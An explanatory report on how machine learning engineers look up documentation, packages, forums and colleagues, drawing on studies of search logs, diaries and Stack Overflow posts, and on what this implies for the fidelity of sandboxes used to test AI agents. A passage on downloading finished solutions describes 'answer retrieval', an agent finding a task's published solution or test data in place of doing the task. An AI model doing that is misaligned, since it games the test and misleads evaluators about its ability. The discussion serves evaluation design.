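# How machine learning engineers use online resources, and what this means for the sandboxes in which AI agents are tested

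## What counts as an online resource, and how researchers measure its use

Machine learning (ML) produces programs, called models, that learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. An ML engineer is anyone who builds, trains, adapts or deploys models, whatever their job title. Much of the work is combining things that other people have published, mostly online: software libraries, trained models, datasets, and written advice on how to use them.

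Researchers and AI companies now test AI agents on the work that machine learning engineers do. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by running commands and using tools in a loop. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that often has restricted or no internet access. How well these tests reflect the job depends partly on which online resources engineers use and whether they could work without them.

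### A running example

Suppose an engineer has 4,000 photographs of leaves, each labelled with one of twelve plant diseases, and wants a model that identifies the disease in a new photograph. Four thousand photographs are usually too few to train a good image model from scratch, so the engineer starts with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on many everyday photographs. The engineer replaces its last layer with one that has twelve outputs, then trains the model a little further on the leaf photographs.

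Nearly all of this relies on outside help. To choose a model, the engineer searches the web, skims a paper that compares a few candidates and goes to a model hub, a public service such as Hugging Face that hosts pretrained models and datasets. The engineer has to download the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the library that runs the model. The library comes from a package registry such as PyPI, which hosts software libraries for the programming language Python. The documentation gives the image size and colour scaling that the model requires. When the training script crashes with an error about the graphics card's driver, the engineer pastes the message into a search engine. When the script runs but accuracy stays low, the engineer asks a colleague or an AI assistant and learns that the training steps were too large.

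Each of these is a lookup, meaning one episode of seeking outside information or files. A lookup starts when the need arises and ends when what was found is used or rejected.

### Information, files and answers made to order

Information is whatever the engineer reads, including search results, question-and-answer posts, documentation and papers. In *How Programmers Find Online Learning Resources*, Arya, Guo and Robillard followed ten programmers who were learning a new technology and sorted the 215 resources the programmers opened by type. The most common type was forum posts, with 51, of which 41 were on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Another 37 were tutorials, and only 8 were reference pages, the formal documentation that lists what each function in a library does.

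Files are packages, models and datasets. Unlike information, they can't be replaced by memory, which matters a good deal for testing. An engineer who knows a library well can skip its documentation, and so can an agent whose training data included it. But no engineer or agent can recall the millions of numbers that make up an image model's weights.

Colleagues and AI assistants produce answers only when someone asks. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, point out that a reader can bookmark a web page and return to it, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time and may answer the same question differently an hour later. The chatbot's user also sees one answer instead of a list of alternatives.

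Some sites fit more than one category. One of the ten programmers was learning Torch, an ML library, and visited the code-hosting site GitHub 15 times because it hosted both the library and its documentation. Blocking GitHub to keep code out of a sandbox would therefore also block that documentation.

### Six ways of measuring use

Researchers have studied lookups through search logs, mined posts, diaries, interviews, surveys and screen recordings, each of which captures a different part of the lookup. Most of the studies cover software developers in general, including some ML engineers.

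Search logs let researchers study online resource use at a large scale. Rao, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Web Search Behavior for Software Engineering Tasks*, sampled a million search sessions from two weeks of US traffic on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and classed 2.1% of the queries as software-related. But a log records only what people typed and clicked, so researchers have to guess the rest. Rao and colleagues guessed the purpose of a query mainly from its wording, so that "error" or "fail" marked it as debugging and "download" as installation. They counted a search as successful if the person stayed more than 30 seconds on the last page opened. This rule counts a search as failed if an engineer reads the answer on the results page and never clicks, and Arya and colleagues recorded four cases in which the results page alone supplied the answer. It also counts a search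 as successful if the engineer spends ten minutes on a useless tutorial. The reported success rates, about 42% to 51% depending on the purpose of the query, are therefore best read as rates of staying on a page.

Code editors keep logs too. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 151.9 million events recorded over two years from 800 users of JetBrains editors. Editor logs don't record what happens in the browser, so they counted a paste with no copy before it as material from outside, and every return to the editor window as a switch of context. Such logs don't show whether a snippet came from Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Records of conversations with AI assistants show more about the user's purpose, because people write out what they want, but they leave out lookups made elsewhere. *Programming by Chat* (2026), for example, draws on 74,998 messages that 899 developers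 sent to assistants inside their editors.

Mined posts are public questions that researchers collect in bulk, usually from Stack Overflow, and sort by subject. *One Documentation Does Not Fit All* (2025), a case study of the documentation for the ML library TensorFlow, describes this as an established way to find developers' pain points. The method is inexpensive, and other researchers can repeat it. But post counts are a poor measure of what engineers look up most, because people mostly post when they have failed to find an existing answer. If the driver error in the leaf project is common, the first engineer to meet it posts a question and the next ten thousand read the reply, so the error produces only one post, the same number as an error that affects a single person. View counts are of limited help because Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, does not break them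 down by date, as *What Challenges Do Developers Face About Checked-in Secrets in Software Artifacts?* (2023) notes. The same study adds two complications: some people post questions that already have answers, and moderators close questions they find too broad (52 of the 779 in its dataset).

Keyword searches can also collect irrelevant posts. For *An analysis of open source software licensing questions in Stack Exchange sites* (2021), the researchers searched for the word "license" and had to discard all 1,268 posts from a law forum that matched on this word alone. The posts they sampled were about subjects such as driver's licences and number plates.

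Diaries can capture the reasoning behind searches. Arya and colleagues asked ten participants to write an entry for every online search about the new technology over five days, giving each step, the thought behind it, the time taken and whether the search worked. Afterwards each participant repeated two of the searches in front of an interviewer. Participants corrected only three entries, which suggests that what they wrote down was accurate, but they may have left some searches out. They handed in 129 entries, or about 2.6 per person per day, and someone who has to fill in a form for every search may well not bother for a ten-second one. The researchers analysed 115 of the entries and state that ten people cannot represent programmers in general.

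Interviews let researchers learn about a longer period, including people's habits and their reasons for trusting a source. But the answers depend on memory, and people may shape them to look sensible. *Knowledge Reuse in ML Prototyping* (Coban, Chrestin and Lichter, 2026) acknowledges both problems in its study of 18 ML developers.

Researchers can use a survey to ask many people the same question, but many may not reply. Sergeyuk and colleagues sent 1,231 invitations and got 67 complete replies, 62 of them usable. Of these respondents, 53.2% said that AI tools had not changed how often they switched context. In the logs, however, returns to the editor window rose by about 6.4 a month among users of the JetBrains assistant and fell by about 7.6 a month among non-users. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that developers don't notice some of the changes in their own work. That is plausible, but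 the survey and the logs came from separate samples, so some of the gap may be due to differences between the survey respondents and the developers in the logs.

Screen recordings come closest to watching the work itself. In *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) analyzed 30 hours of video in which 11 professional developers streamed their programming live and talked as they worked. The developers spent 4% of their debugging time and 5% of their other programming time consulting outside resources, in visits that averaged 35 to 39 seconds. Many ordinary visits must therefore be shorter than the 30 seconds that Rao and colleagues required for success. The developers were experienced and worked on their own open-source projects, none of them ML projects, in front of an audience and before AI chatbots were in general use. The researchers also excluded videos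 that consisted mostly of chat with viewers, so they missed a good deal of the time developers spent asking other people questions.

Estimates of how much working time developers spend debugging vary widely with the method used. Alaboudi and LaToza compared three sources: an earlier study based on editor logs put the share at 14%, developers' own estimates ranged from 20% to 60%, and the recordings gave an average of 48%. Some of that spread comes from differing definitions, since the logs counted only time inside the debugger, a tool for stepping through a program, and missed debugging done by other means.

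Files are the least visible resource in nearly all of this research. An engineer who types an install command produces no search query and no post. Alaboudi and LaToza counted library installation as "other", along with note-taking and moving between folders, so their 4% and 5% leave it out. Those percentages would badly understate how much the leaf project needs the internet, because its downloads take only a few minutes of attention but nothing works without them.

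### Weighing value against cost

The most common explanation of why people choose one source over another is information foraging theory, which Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, adapted from biologists' models of how animals look for food. An animal does well if it gains the most energy for the time it spends. A person looking for information, on this account, tries to gain the most useful information for the time spent. As a formula:

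R = U / (Ts + Th)

Here R is the rate of gain, U is the value of what the person finds, Ts is the time spent searching, and Th is the time spent reading and using the finds. Value depends on the task. For example, a page about graphics drivers is very useful to an engineer dealing with a crash, but has no value to them the next day.

Suppose, for example, that a Stack Overflow thread has a 50% chance of fixing the driver error and takes 3 minutes to find and read, while working through the library's source code has a 90% chance and takes 45 minutes. On average, the thread provides 1/6 of a solution per minute and the source code 1/50. The engineer therefore tries the thread first, even though it is less likely to work.

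The theory also treats information as lying in patches, such as web pages or folders. A person should leave a patch once the rate of gain from it drops to the average available elsewhere. People can't see what a patch contains before they open it, so they judge it by its "scent", meaning cues such as a title, a preview or the number of votes on an answer. They also choose a "diet" of sources, ignoring any source that returns less for the time it takes than the better sources already yield, however often they come across it. Pirolli and Card's example is junk mail, which is no more worth reading when more of it arrives.

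In Pirolli and Card's theory, people act on estimates of value and cost, which may be wrong, and settle for what is good enough. In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) checked such estimates among developers moving through source code. More than half of the developers' choices yielded less value than they had predicted, and nearly 40% cost more than predicted. Henley therefore writes the rule as picking the option with the highest ratio of expected value to expected cost, E(v)/E(c).

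It is less certain how the theory applies to AI assistants. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest, as hypotheses for later testing, that phrasing a question well for a chatbot takes more effort than typing keywords into a search engine, and that a conversation works as a single patch that keeps growing. An assistant inside the code editor that can read the failing script itself probably makes asking easier.

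In terms of the theory, a sandbox that blocks a source makes the effort of using it unlimited, so a person or agent who loses the best source moves on to the next best. Without Stack Overflow, the 45 minutes in the source code become worthwhile. The task may still get done, but more slowly and by a different route, and the score then partly reflects skill at that route.

### Sandboxes and faithfulness

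A sandbox isolates an agent's actions from other computers and gives every agent the same starting point. Its designers also decide what the agent can reach. A closed sandbox has no network access, so the agent can use only what the designers installed beforehand. This can include a frozen snapshot, which is a stored copy of web pages, documentation or packages from a fixed date. A filtered sandbox limits network access through rules, such as a list of permitted sites. An open sandbox has general internet access, restricted at most by written instructions.

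The leaf task differs between sandboxes. In a closed sandbox, the agent can adapt a pretrained model only if one has been included, which largely removes the choice of model, a real part of the engineer's job. A filtered sandbox might allow PyPI and Hugging Face but no search engine, so the agent can download any model it can name but has to deal with the driver error from memory. In an open sandbox, the agent can do whatever the engineer did. It can also look for an existing solution to the same leaf dataset, which the engineer's employer would welcome but the test's designers would not.

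A sandbox is faithful to the extent that a score earned in it predicts performance under working conditions. Resembling a workplace doesn't guarantee this. The open sandbox is most like the engineer's office, but when a finished solution is available online, the score may measure little more than a successful search. A closed sandbox can look nothing like an office and still predict well, if the skills it leaves untested matter little or correlate with the ones it tests. A test may also rank two agents correctly but give a poor estimate of how often either would succeed at work. That is enough for choosing between them, but not for deciding whether to hand the job over. Working conditions also vary. An engineer at a bank whose firewall blocks most of the web already works in something close to a filtered sandbox, and a test that is faithful to that job may be a poor guide to the same job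 at a start-up.

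## How a lookup proceeds, from the first query to reused code

A typical lookup has six steps. The engineer notices a need, picks a source, writes a query, judges the results, tries out whatever looks promising, and adapts or discards it. Engineers also skip steps, repeat them, and give up partway. The six-step sequence is still useful because researchers have measured the steps separately and a sandbox can interfere with any of them.

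Almost all of these measurements predate AI assistants. For the best-known work, *Two Studies of Opportunistic Programming* (2009), Brandt, Guo and colleagues watched students build a web application and then analysed search queries from July 2008. Rao and colleagues analysed Bing queries from 1 to 15 May 2020 (despite their paper's 2019 date), two and a half years before ChatGPT was released. The percentages therefore describe how developers worked when a search engine was the main way to ask a question. The steps of a lookup have probably changed less, since someone who asks a chatbot still has to word a question and decide whether to trust the answer.

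### The need

Brandt and colleagues gave 20 Stanford students two and a half hours to build a web chat room with five features. The students had 8.3 years of programming experience on average, but 13 rated themselves as novices in at least one of the technologies involved. They could use anything on the web and any code they had written before. On average they spent 19% of their programming time on the web, or 25.5 of 135 minutes, over 18 visits. Half of all visits lasted less than 47 seconds and made up only 14% of the time online, while the longest tenth made up 41%.

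The researchers attribute this spread to three reasons for going online. The longest visits, of tens of minutes, were for learning something new, usually from a tutorial. Visits of about a minute were for clarifying something the student half knew, such as how to do in one programming language what they could already do in another. The shortest visits were for reminders. One student who was good at writing database queries forgot where a clause belonged, searched, read a few lines and returned to the code within ten seconds. Another copied six lines of database connection code from the official documentation. He said he had copied them hundreds of times and had never learned them because he knew they would always be there.

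In the leaf project, reading up on how to adapt a pretrained model would be learning. Checking how a particular library replaces a model's last layer would be clarification, and looking up the order of a function's arguments would be a reminder.

Reminders may well be the most common of these, at least among people who use a tool regularly. Brandt and colleagues examined 252 search sessions from a help site for Adobe Flex, a framework for building web applications, and classed 196 (78%) as reminders and the other 56 as learning. But the sessions came from only 19 users, all of whom had searched the site on at least ten occasions, and the researchers had to guess from the queries how much each user already knew.

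An agent needs few reminders about a library that its training data covered, so a closed sandbox barely hinders it. But if the library was released or changed after the training cutoff, the agent has to look it up, and it can't do that in a closed sandbox.

Rao and colleagues sorted six million software queries by purpose. Debugging was the most common, but no purpose dominated. In the table, an API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that other programs call to use a library or service. Success again means only that the person stayed on the last page for more than 30 seconds.

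| Purpose | What the person wants | Share of queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | To fix an error | 21.5% | 49.0% |
| How-to | To accomplish a specific task | 19.0% | 51.3% |
| Learning | To understand a topic or compare tools | 18.5% | 50.2% |
| API | Details of a particular function or interface | 17.7% | 49.7% |
| Installation | To install a program or package | 12.0% | 46.1% |
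| Navigation | To reach a site they already know | 11.3% | 41.6% |

The success rates mean little for the last two rows, because someone who wants a download page or a familiar site can finish in a few seconds.

One kind of query often leads to another. Within a session, 33% of how-to queries led to an API query and 20.6% to a debugging query. A debugging query came before 14% of installation queries. Rao and colleagues interpret this as people fixing the error by installing a missing package. If so, an agent that can look up such an error but can't install packages would be unable to fix it.

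Rao and colleagues point to a finer breakdown in an earlier study of 60 developers, which divided searches into 34 tasks. The developers worked for two Chinese outsourcing companies, and software on their computers recorded 12,051 queries in two weeks, or about 200 per developer. The researchers then asked 235 software engineers in 21 countries how often they did each task and how hard it was to find what they wanted. Looking up unfamiliar terms and error messages ranked among the most frequent tasks. Finding fixes for performance bugs and finding public datasets for testing a new algorithm were among the hardest. Respondents complained that good datasets were rare and that the ones they found were often incomplete or out of date.

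ML engineers routinely search for datasets, but none of the 12,051 queries was for one. The researchers added the task to their list only because an algorithm developer mentioned it in an interview. Studies of developers in general can easily miss needs common among ML engineers.

The 60 developers spent a median of 15% of their working time searching online. That is close to the 19% among the students in Brandt and colleagues' study but far above the 4% to 5% that Alaboudi and LaToza measured in live-streamed programming. Familiarity with the work probably explains much of the gap, since the streamers knew their own projects and most of the students were new to some of the technology. Among the 60, the share ranged from 5%, for a project manager busy with planning, to 35%, for a recent graduate on her first project. An ML engineer who moves to a new kind of data or model probably spends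 a larger share of time searching than one who maintains a familiar system.

### The choice of source

Most lookups start at a search engine, even when the answer is on a site the developer knows well. The 60 developers typed 34% of their queries into the search boxes of sites such as Stack Overflow and its Chinese counterpart, CSDN, mostly to ask general questions. When they had an error message, they nearly always pasted it into a search engine, although most of the answers were on those sites.

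One reason to start with a search engine is that documentation is scattered. In *Where does Google find API documentation?*, Treude and Aniche (2018) found it spread over many sources, with GitHub and Stack Overflow prominent among the search results. A sandbox that permits only a library's official site would therefore block much of what people read about that library.

People also have preferences about resources before they search. The ten programmers in the diary study by Arya and colleagues recorded 52 such preferences, 27 for a particular kind of resource, such as a video, and 25 for a particular style, such as a high-level overview. A preference can lead someone to skip a good result. In one search, the programmer learning Torch skipped several Stack Overflow pages because they wanted to rely on the documentation.

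The resources programmers open also depend on the kind of question. Forum posts made up 12 of the 19 resources the ten programmers opened while debugging, 28 of the 74 they opened for questions about how to do something, and 10 of the 75 they opened for conceptual questions, such as what a term means or how two functions differ. Another 22 of those 75 were articles. These are small numbers from people learning something new, but they suggest that blocking forums would hinder debugging most.

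### The query

Developers tend to write short, simply worded queries that leave out function words such as "the" and "to", according to *Googling for Software Development* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of a study by the software researcher Andre Hora. Hora examined 1.3 million queries to popular programming sites and found that they were typically three words long and began with a keyword such as "Python". Rao and colleagues found a higher average of 5.2 words, compared with 3.8 for queries on other subjects. They attribute the extra length to error messages, which people often search for in full.

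Short queries work partly because a search can succeed without the right word. Several students in Brandt and colleagues' study searched for "javascript thread", although JavaScript had no threads in the sense they meant. All of them quickly found a forum or blog post that named the timer function they needed. Another student, trying to recall a command from a library he had used before, searched for "request" because he thought the name was probably similar. Forums and blogs contain many such inexact terms, so a search engine can match a wrong term to a page that also has the right one.

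The command that installs a package from a registry needs the package's exact name, so an agent without a search engine can't start from a rough description.

People rarely need many queries. Users of the Adobe help site averaged 1.45 per session, and Rao and colleagues found an average of 2.2 different queries in software sessions and 3.1 in others. Rewording a query seems to help. On the Adobe site, 48% of queries led to a click before a rewording and 66% after. Queries that mix ordinary words with code terms also become more common during a session, rising from 14% of first queries to 42% of eighth queries. Users may have picked up the right terms from the results, or perhaps only unusual problems take eight queries.

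### Judging the results

Programmers use cues to decide which pages to open. Arya and colleagues counted 246 of these cues in the diaries. The most common kind, with 66, was a recommendation, such as a place near the top of the results or a high number of votes. In 53 cases the page seemed to meet a requirement the programmer had in mind, in 44 the site or author was familiar, in 35 the source had authority, and in 31 the title or preview contained the right keywords. Programmers trusted the search engine's ranking a great deal. One said they didn't usually read the question on a Stack Overflow page because they relied on Google to have found the exact answer.

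Brandt and colleagues saw students open several results in separate tabs and skim them all before choosing one. Some students judged pages by appearance, such as whether they were full of advertisements or used syntax highlighting. One avoided any page that advertised "free scripts", reasoning that most developers don't write like that.

The ten diary-keepers judged the pages they opened mainly on content. Of their 117 remarks, 64 were about the content itself, such as how detailed, readable or up to date it was, 35 were about whether it fitted their own problem, and 18 were about how the page was organised. In eleven cases, the programmer decided from the results page alone that the search would fail, and reworded it or gave up without opening a page.

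Rao and colleagues conclude, on rather weak evidence, that search engines serve software queries worse than other queries. People clicked slightly fewer results for software queries (0.41 per query, compared with 0.45) and spent less time on the pages they opened (270 seconds, compared with 308), but quick, successful lookups also produce this pattern. People also reworded software queries more heavily, which is better evidence of difficulty.

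Many of the cues come from the live web rather than the page's text, so a frozen, text-only snapshot leaves out the votes, the ranking and much of what makes a site look reliable or shabby. The snapshot may still contain every answer, but good advice is harder to tell from bad. How much this affects an agent depends on how much it relies on the same cues as people, which can't be determined from these studies.

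### Trying the code, then adapting or discarding it

Developers often run code before they understand it. In Brandt and colleagues' lab, students who found a promising tutorial tended to experiment with its code before reading the surrounding text. In 90 seconds, one student copied four lines, deleted two, changed the names and values in the others and tested the result. Students could often skip the explanation if the code worked, and they at least knew which part to read if it didn't. About a third of the code in the students' projects came straight from the web, often around ten lines at a time.

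Students were less careful with code they thought they understood. When they copied a few lines to clear up a detail, they often moved on without testing them. The original code was usually correct, but they made small mistakes when adapting it, such as renaming a variable in one place and forgetting another. When the error surfaced later, they tended to look for it in their most recent code, so it took longer to find.

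Some fixes required little understanding. One student got a baffling error message and searched for its full text. The first page he opened had a forum post that showed the faulty line next to a corrected one. He made the same correction and fixed the bug without fully understanding the cause.

Running the code is a quick and fairly reliable test for a chat room, because its faults are usually visible. Faults in ML code can be harder to see. If the engineer in the leaf project copies the colour scaling for a different pretrained model, the script will still run and train the model, but the model will be less accurate. The engineer may not notice until after hours of training, and low accuracy has many other possible causes. ML engineers therefore have more reason to check the documentation before they run something, or to ask a person who has used the same model.

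Developers also discard a lot of what they find. The 235 engineers in the survey rated searches for reusable code snippets among their most frequent and most difficult. They complained that search engines ignore the symbols that matter in code, and that many snippets are badly written. One respondent found it easier to write the code themselves or reuse their own earlier code than to trust a stranger's.

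At the other extreme, three of Brandt and colleagues' 20 students downloaded an existing chat room application. The researchers had anticipated this and required one unusual feature, a history limited to the last ten messages, so that everyone would have to do some programming. They had told the students to treat the task as a hobby project, for which downloading an application was a sensible shortcut. For an agent under test, it would be close to answer retrieval, which means finding a task's published solution or test data instead of doing the task. Because the behaviour is the same in both cases, designers who want to allow ordinary reuse but forbid answer retrieval have to define the difference themselves.

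### How ML developers describe their lookups

Between December 2024 and March 2025, Coban and colleagues interviewed 18 ML developers, 12 from industry and six from universities, with six months to nine years of ML experience. The interviews lasted 32 to 87 minutes. Participants talked through how they would approach a made-up task in which they had the map of a public building and a large set of labelled walking patterns, and had to train a model that assigns a new walking pattern to one of four groups. Two researchers then read the transcripts and counted how many participants mentioned each practice.

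| Part of the lookup | Number of the 18 developers who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| What they look for | ML algorithms 12; code snippets or repositories 12; general solution patterns 11; foundations such as common metrics 8; terminology 7; step-by-step instructions 6; ML libraries 6; pretrained models 4 |
| Search tools | Web search engines 18; search engines for scholarly literature 10; language models such as ChatGPT 9 |
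| Sources | Colleagues or experts 17; blog articles 16; Stack Overflow 14; scientific papers 11; technical documentation 10; videos 10; their own old code 10; code repositories 9; books 6 |
| How they evaluate a find | By its quality 18; by running it 15; by intuition 10 |
| Signs of quality | Fit with their own problem 17; compatibility with their tools 15; writing style 14; ease of understanding 14; recognised author or publisher 14; recent date 14; examples, code or tutorials 12; community feedback 12; openness about decisions and results 11; effort needed for reuse 10; match with what they already know 8; frequent citation 6 |

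In most respects these developers resemble the programmers in the older studies. Ten first looked for something they could run and eight for the idea behind a solution, though some did both. One found it easier to work out why an existing solution works than to design one from scratch. Most checked whether a solution fitted their problem and data before spending more effort on it. If reuse looked like too much work, for instance because the code was in an incompatible programming language, they dropped the solution even if it would have performed well. Information foraging theory predicts this kind of trade-off between value and effort.

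The ML developers looked for somewhat different things than Brandt and colleagues' students, who mostly knew what they wanted to build and looked up how to build it. Twelve of the ML developers also looked for algorithms that might suit the problem, usually in overviews of when to use which method. Eleven used scientific papers, including five of the six academics, although two participants from industry found papers too specific. Documentation was more commonly used in industry, where eight of its ten users worked. A lookup can therefore decide an ML engineer's whole approach, and an agent without access to papers and overviews has to choose its approach from what it learned in training.

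Only four participants mentioned looking for a pretrained model, probably because there is no obvious one for their task, walking patterns in a building. The leaf project would start with a pretrained model. A different task could have produced quite different counts in that part of the table.

The study has other limits. Participants described what they would do, but nobody observed them, so the 15 who said they test code by running it were reporting a preference. The researchers found them through professional networks, and 18 people are too few for reliable percentages. Nine of the 18 used language models, but in another sample of this size the share could easily have been a third or two-thirds. Nine is also very likely too low for 2026, because the interviews took place before coding agents came into wide use. The list of practices is more reliable than the counts. Only four of the 89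 codes, or labels, that the researchers assigned to participants' statements came up just once, so a few more interviews would probably have added little.

### Colleagues, company code and old projects

Of the 18 ML developers, more consulted colleagues or experts than used any other source in the table, including blogs and Stack Overflow. Some hesitated to ask because they didn't want to disturb anyone. Brandt et al., whose own studies left out colleagues as a source, also note that interrupting a colleague is a much greater burden than making a web query but may produce much better information.

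Developers often want information from each other that no public site has. Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, observed 17 developers at Microsoft in 90-minute sessions and sorted the information the developers sought into 21 types. The developers most often wanted to keep track of their coworkers and of the files and other products of the team's work. They most often had to put off questions about design and program behaviour, such as why someone had written code in a particular way. In many cases the only person who knew was unavailable, so the developer had to leave the task for later.

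Venolia (2010) gives figures for individual questions in *The Next IDE*, a set of slides that draws on the same observations. Developers spent one minute on average trying to find out what their coworkers had been doing, and they usually succeeded. They spent two minutes on average, and at most 21, trying to find out what code had put a program in a certain state, and they put this question off more often than they answered it.

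Sometimes even a written record wasn't enough. Ko and colleagues saw developers try to reproduce a failure from a bug report that left out a crucial setting. A few connected remotely to the bug reporter's computer to get around this. Others needed to use code that only its author fully understood, or asked the author what a piece of code was for.

Company code is another private source. Google keeps most of its code in a single repository, which its developers can search. For *How Developers Search for Code*, Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum logged the searches of 27 Google developers over two weeks in 2013 and, before many of the searches, used a short survey to ask what the developers wanted to know. The developers made 12 queries per weekday on average, with a median of six. Half of the search sessions lasted under 90 seconds. The queries averaged only 1.85 words, perhaps because in 61% of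 the survey responses the developers were at least somewhat familiar with the code they were searching for.

About a third of their questions were requests for examples, mostly of how to use a particular function or library. Another quarter were about what a piece of code did. The remaining 40% or so were about where something was, why it was failing, what a change would affect, and who had edited a file or could approve an edit. A public search engine can't answer any of these questions about private code. The 27 developers were acquaintances of the researchers and had an unusually good search tool, so developers at other companies may search much less often. But anyone who works on a large shared codebase will have similar questions.

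The third private source is the engineer's own past work. Ten of Coban and colleagues' 18 participants searched their old code, though it was sometimes too disorganised to help much. To keep track of what they found, eight took notes and seven kept browser tabs open, but ten relied on memory alone for at least some of it. Much of what an experienced ML engineer has learned from earlier lookups is therefore not in any file that a test designer could copy into a sandbox.

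For these reasons, internet access alone does not reproduce a workplace. Suppose the leaf model does well on ten diseases and badly on the other two. On the web, the engineer can find general advice about uneven datasets and similar-looking classes. A colleague remembers that a contractor mixed up those two labels in one batch of photographs. The company's repository contains a script that corrects the batch, and a folder from last year's project has training settings that worked on similar images. The engineer can use all of this to solve the problem in an afternoon. An agent with only the internet might try one general remedy after another. Its low score would then be due largely to missing information, and it might do much better if it could use the repository and ask questions.

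A test can also make the work too easy. If the designers correct the labels beforehand, explain the data fully and state exactly how they will measure success, the agent doesn't have to work any of this out. A high score then shows that the agent can train a good model once somebody has answered the questions that the developers studied by Ko and colleagues so often had to put off. That may be all the designers want to know, but the test leaves out work that takes real engineers a good deal of time.

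People who take the same test for comparison also lose their private sources, although Brandt and colleagues did let their students use code they had written before. An engineer working in an unfamiliar sandbox with the whole web, but without colleagues, company code or their own old projects, will probably do worse than at their own desk. An agent that equals that result may therefore still fall short of what the engineer achieves at work.

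## What ML engineers ask on Stack Overflow, in GitHub issues and of documentation

Stack Overflow, GitHub issues and official documentation all offer public written help, but they differ in who writes it and when. On Stack Overflow, anyone can ask or answer a question, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. On GitHub, each software project has an issue tracker, a public list where users report faults, request features and ask questions. The project's maintainers, who look after its code, may reply. Maintainers usually write the documentation too, but they write it before users ask their questions.

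People mostly post when existing pages haven't solved their problem, so posts and issues are better evidence of shortcomings in the documentation than of what engineers routinely look up.

### What people ask on Stack Overflow

In *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (2019), Islam, Nguyen and colleagues classified 3,243 posts about ten ML libraries by stage of work. They started with about 48,000 questions and kept those with at least five more upvotes than downvotes. Three doctoral students each assigned every post to a stage, or to a separate category if the problem wasn't really about ML. They disagreed on 177 posts (5%) and settled those in meetings.

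| Stage | Typical question | Median share across libraries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | How to get data into the format the library needs | 20% | Caffe, 14% | H2O, 41% |
| Modelling | How to create, choose, convert or save a model | 27% | Weka, 20% | Mahout, 44% |
| Training | Why training crashes, is slow or gives poor accuracy | 18% | Mahout, 8% | Keras, 25% |
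| Evaluation | How to measure a model's performance | 6% | Caffe, 1% | Weka, 10% |
| Tuning | How to search for better settings | 1% | Four libraries, 0% | H2O, 6% |
| Prediction | How to use a trained model on new data | 5% | H2O, 0% | Weka, 11% |
| Outside ML | Installation, versions, custom code | 16% | H2O and MLlib, 6% | Theano, 35% |

The medians give each library equal weight, although TensorFlow accounts for 1,334 of the posts and H2O for only 17. Weighting by the number of posts barely changes the results. Modelling accounts for 27%, data preparation and training for about 20% each, and questions outside ML for 17%. But the extreme values should be read with care, since H2O's 41% for data preparation comes from only seven posts.

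Islam and colleagues conclude that creating a model is the hardest stage, followed by data preparation. Their question counts don't quite show this, since a stage can attract many questions simply because everyone goes through it. Tuning may attract few questions because people can try out settings themselves, or never get that far.

Some of the differences between libraries have clear causes. Weka and MLlib use unusual data formats, so more of their users ask how to load data. Creating a model in Caffe requires two configuration files as well as code, and questions about Caffe are often about creating models. Keras has an unusually high share of posts (5.5%, against a median of 0.75%) about shape mismatches, in which the dimensions of the data don't fit what a layer of the model expects. The cause can be small. In a similar post about TensorFlow, the library rejected a single 64-by-64 colour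 picture because the model expected a batch, which has an extra dimension for the number of pictures.

Unlike a shape mismatch, some mistakes don't stop the program. Another user compared two functions that reached the same accuracy, one after 5 rounds of training and the other after 60. The slower function needed the data to be shuffled before each round, but the user had received no warning. Someone in that position has no error message to search for and has to describe the symptoms to a person who might recognise them.

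*Why is Developing Machine Learning Applications Challenging?* (Alshangiti, Liu and colleagues, 2019) ranks the stages differently. It uses 684 hand-sorted questions from 50 people who had each asked at least ten about ML. About half of the questions without an accepted answer concerned data preparation or setup and deployment (configuring the computer and putting a finished model into use). The two rankings differ partly because Islam and colleagues counted popular questions and put installation outside ML, while Alshangiti and colleagues counted questions without an accepted answer. Building a model seems to produce the most questions, while setup problems are the hardest to get answered, perhaps because they depend on details of one person's computer. Data preparation comes second in both rankings.

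Researchers have also used topic models, programs that group posts by the words that tend to occur together. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2019), in *What do developers know about machine learning*, ran one on 28,010 posts and labelled 44 topics. The largest topic was errors in code, and about 51% of the posts concerned some aspect of implementation. But when two of the researchers read 230 posts, they agreed with the assigned topic for only 151, so the sizes of individual topics are approximate.

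Most questions are practical. Alshangiti and colleagues judged that 66% of the 684 questions they studied required only knowing how to implement something, such as which function to call. Another 31% required knowledge of ML concepts, and 3% required both. They had expected a more even split, and suspect that many developers start building before they understand the method. It is equally plausible that people ask conceptual questions elsewhere, since Stack Overflow is a programming site. Bangash and colleagues noticed that theoretical questions there tended to go unanswered.

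### How long questions wait for an answer

ML questions have taken much longer than most to get an answer. Alshangiti and colleagues analysed 86,983 of them from 2008 to 2018 and found a median wait of 230 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for questions about web development. An earlier analysis of about 1.3 million questions on all subjects found an average wait of 15 minutes, so web development isn't unusually fast.

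Across ML subjects, an average of 61% of questions never got an accepted answer, compared with 48% across a broad sample of 5,000 subjects. Some people forget to mark a good answer as accepted, but ML questions were also more likely to get no reply. In Bangash and colleagues' sample, 56% had no accepted answer and 19% had no answer at all.

A shortage of experts is one likely reason. Alshangiti and colleagues rated the expertise of 50 randomly chosen users in each field and found far fewer experts in ML than in web development. Poor tagging may add to the problem. Stack Overflow users tag their questions, and experts can follow the tags they know about. Of the 151 posts that Bangash and colleagues' program classified correctly, 85 lacked the tag for their topic. For example, someone who asked which attribute in a dataset influenced the result hadn't used the tag "feature selection", probably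 because they didn't know the term.

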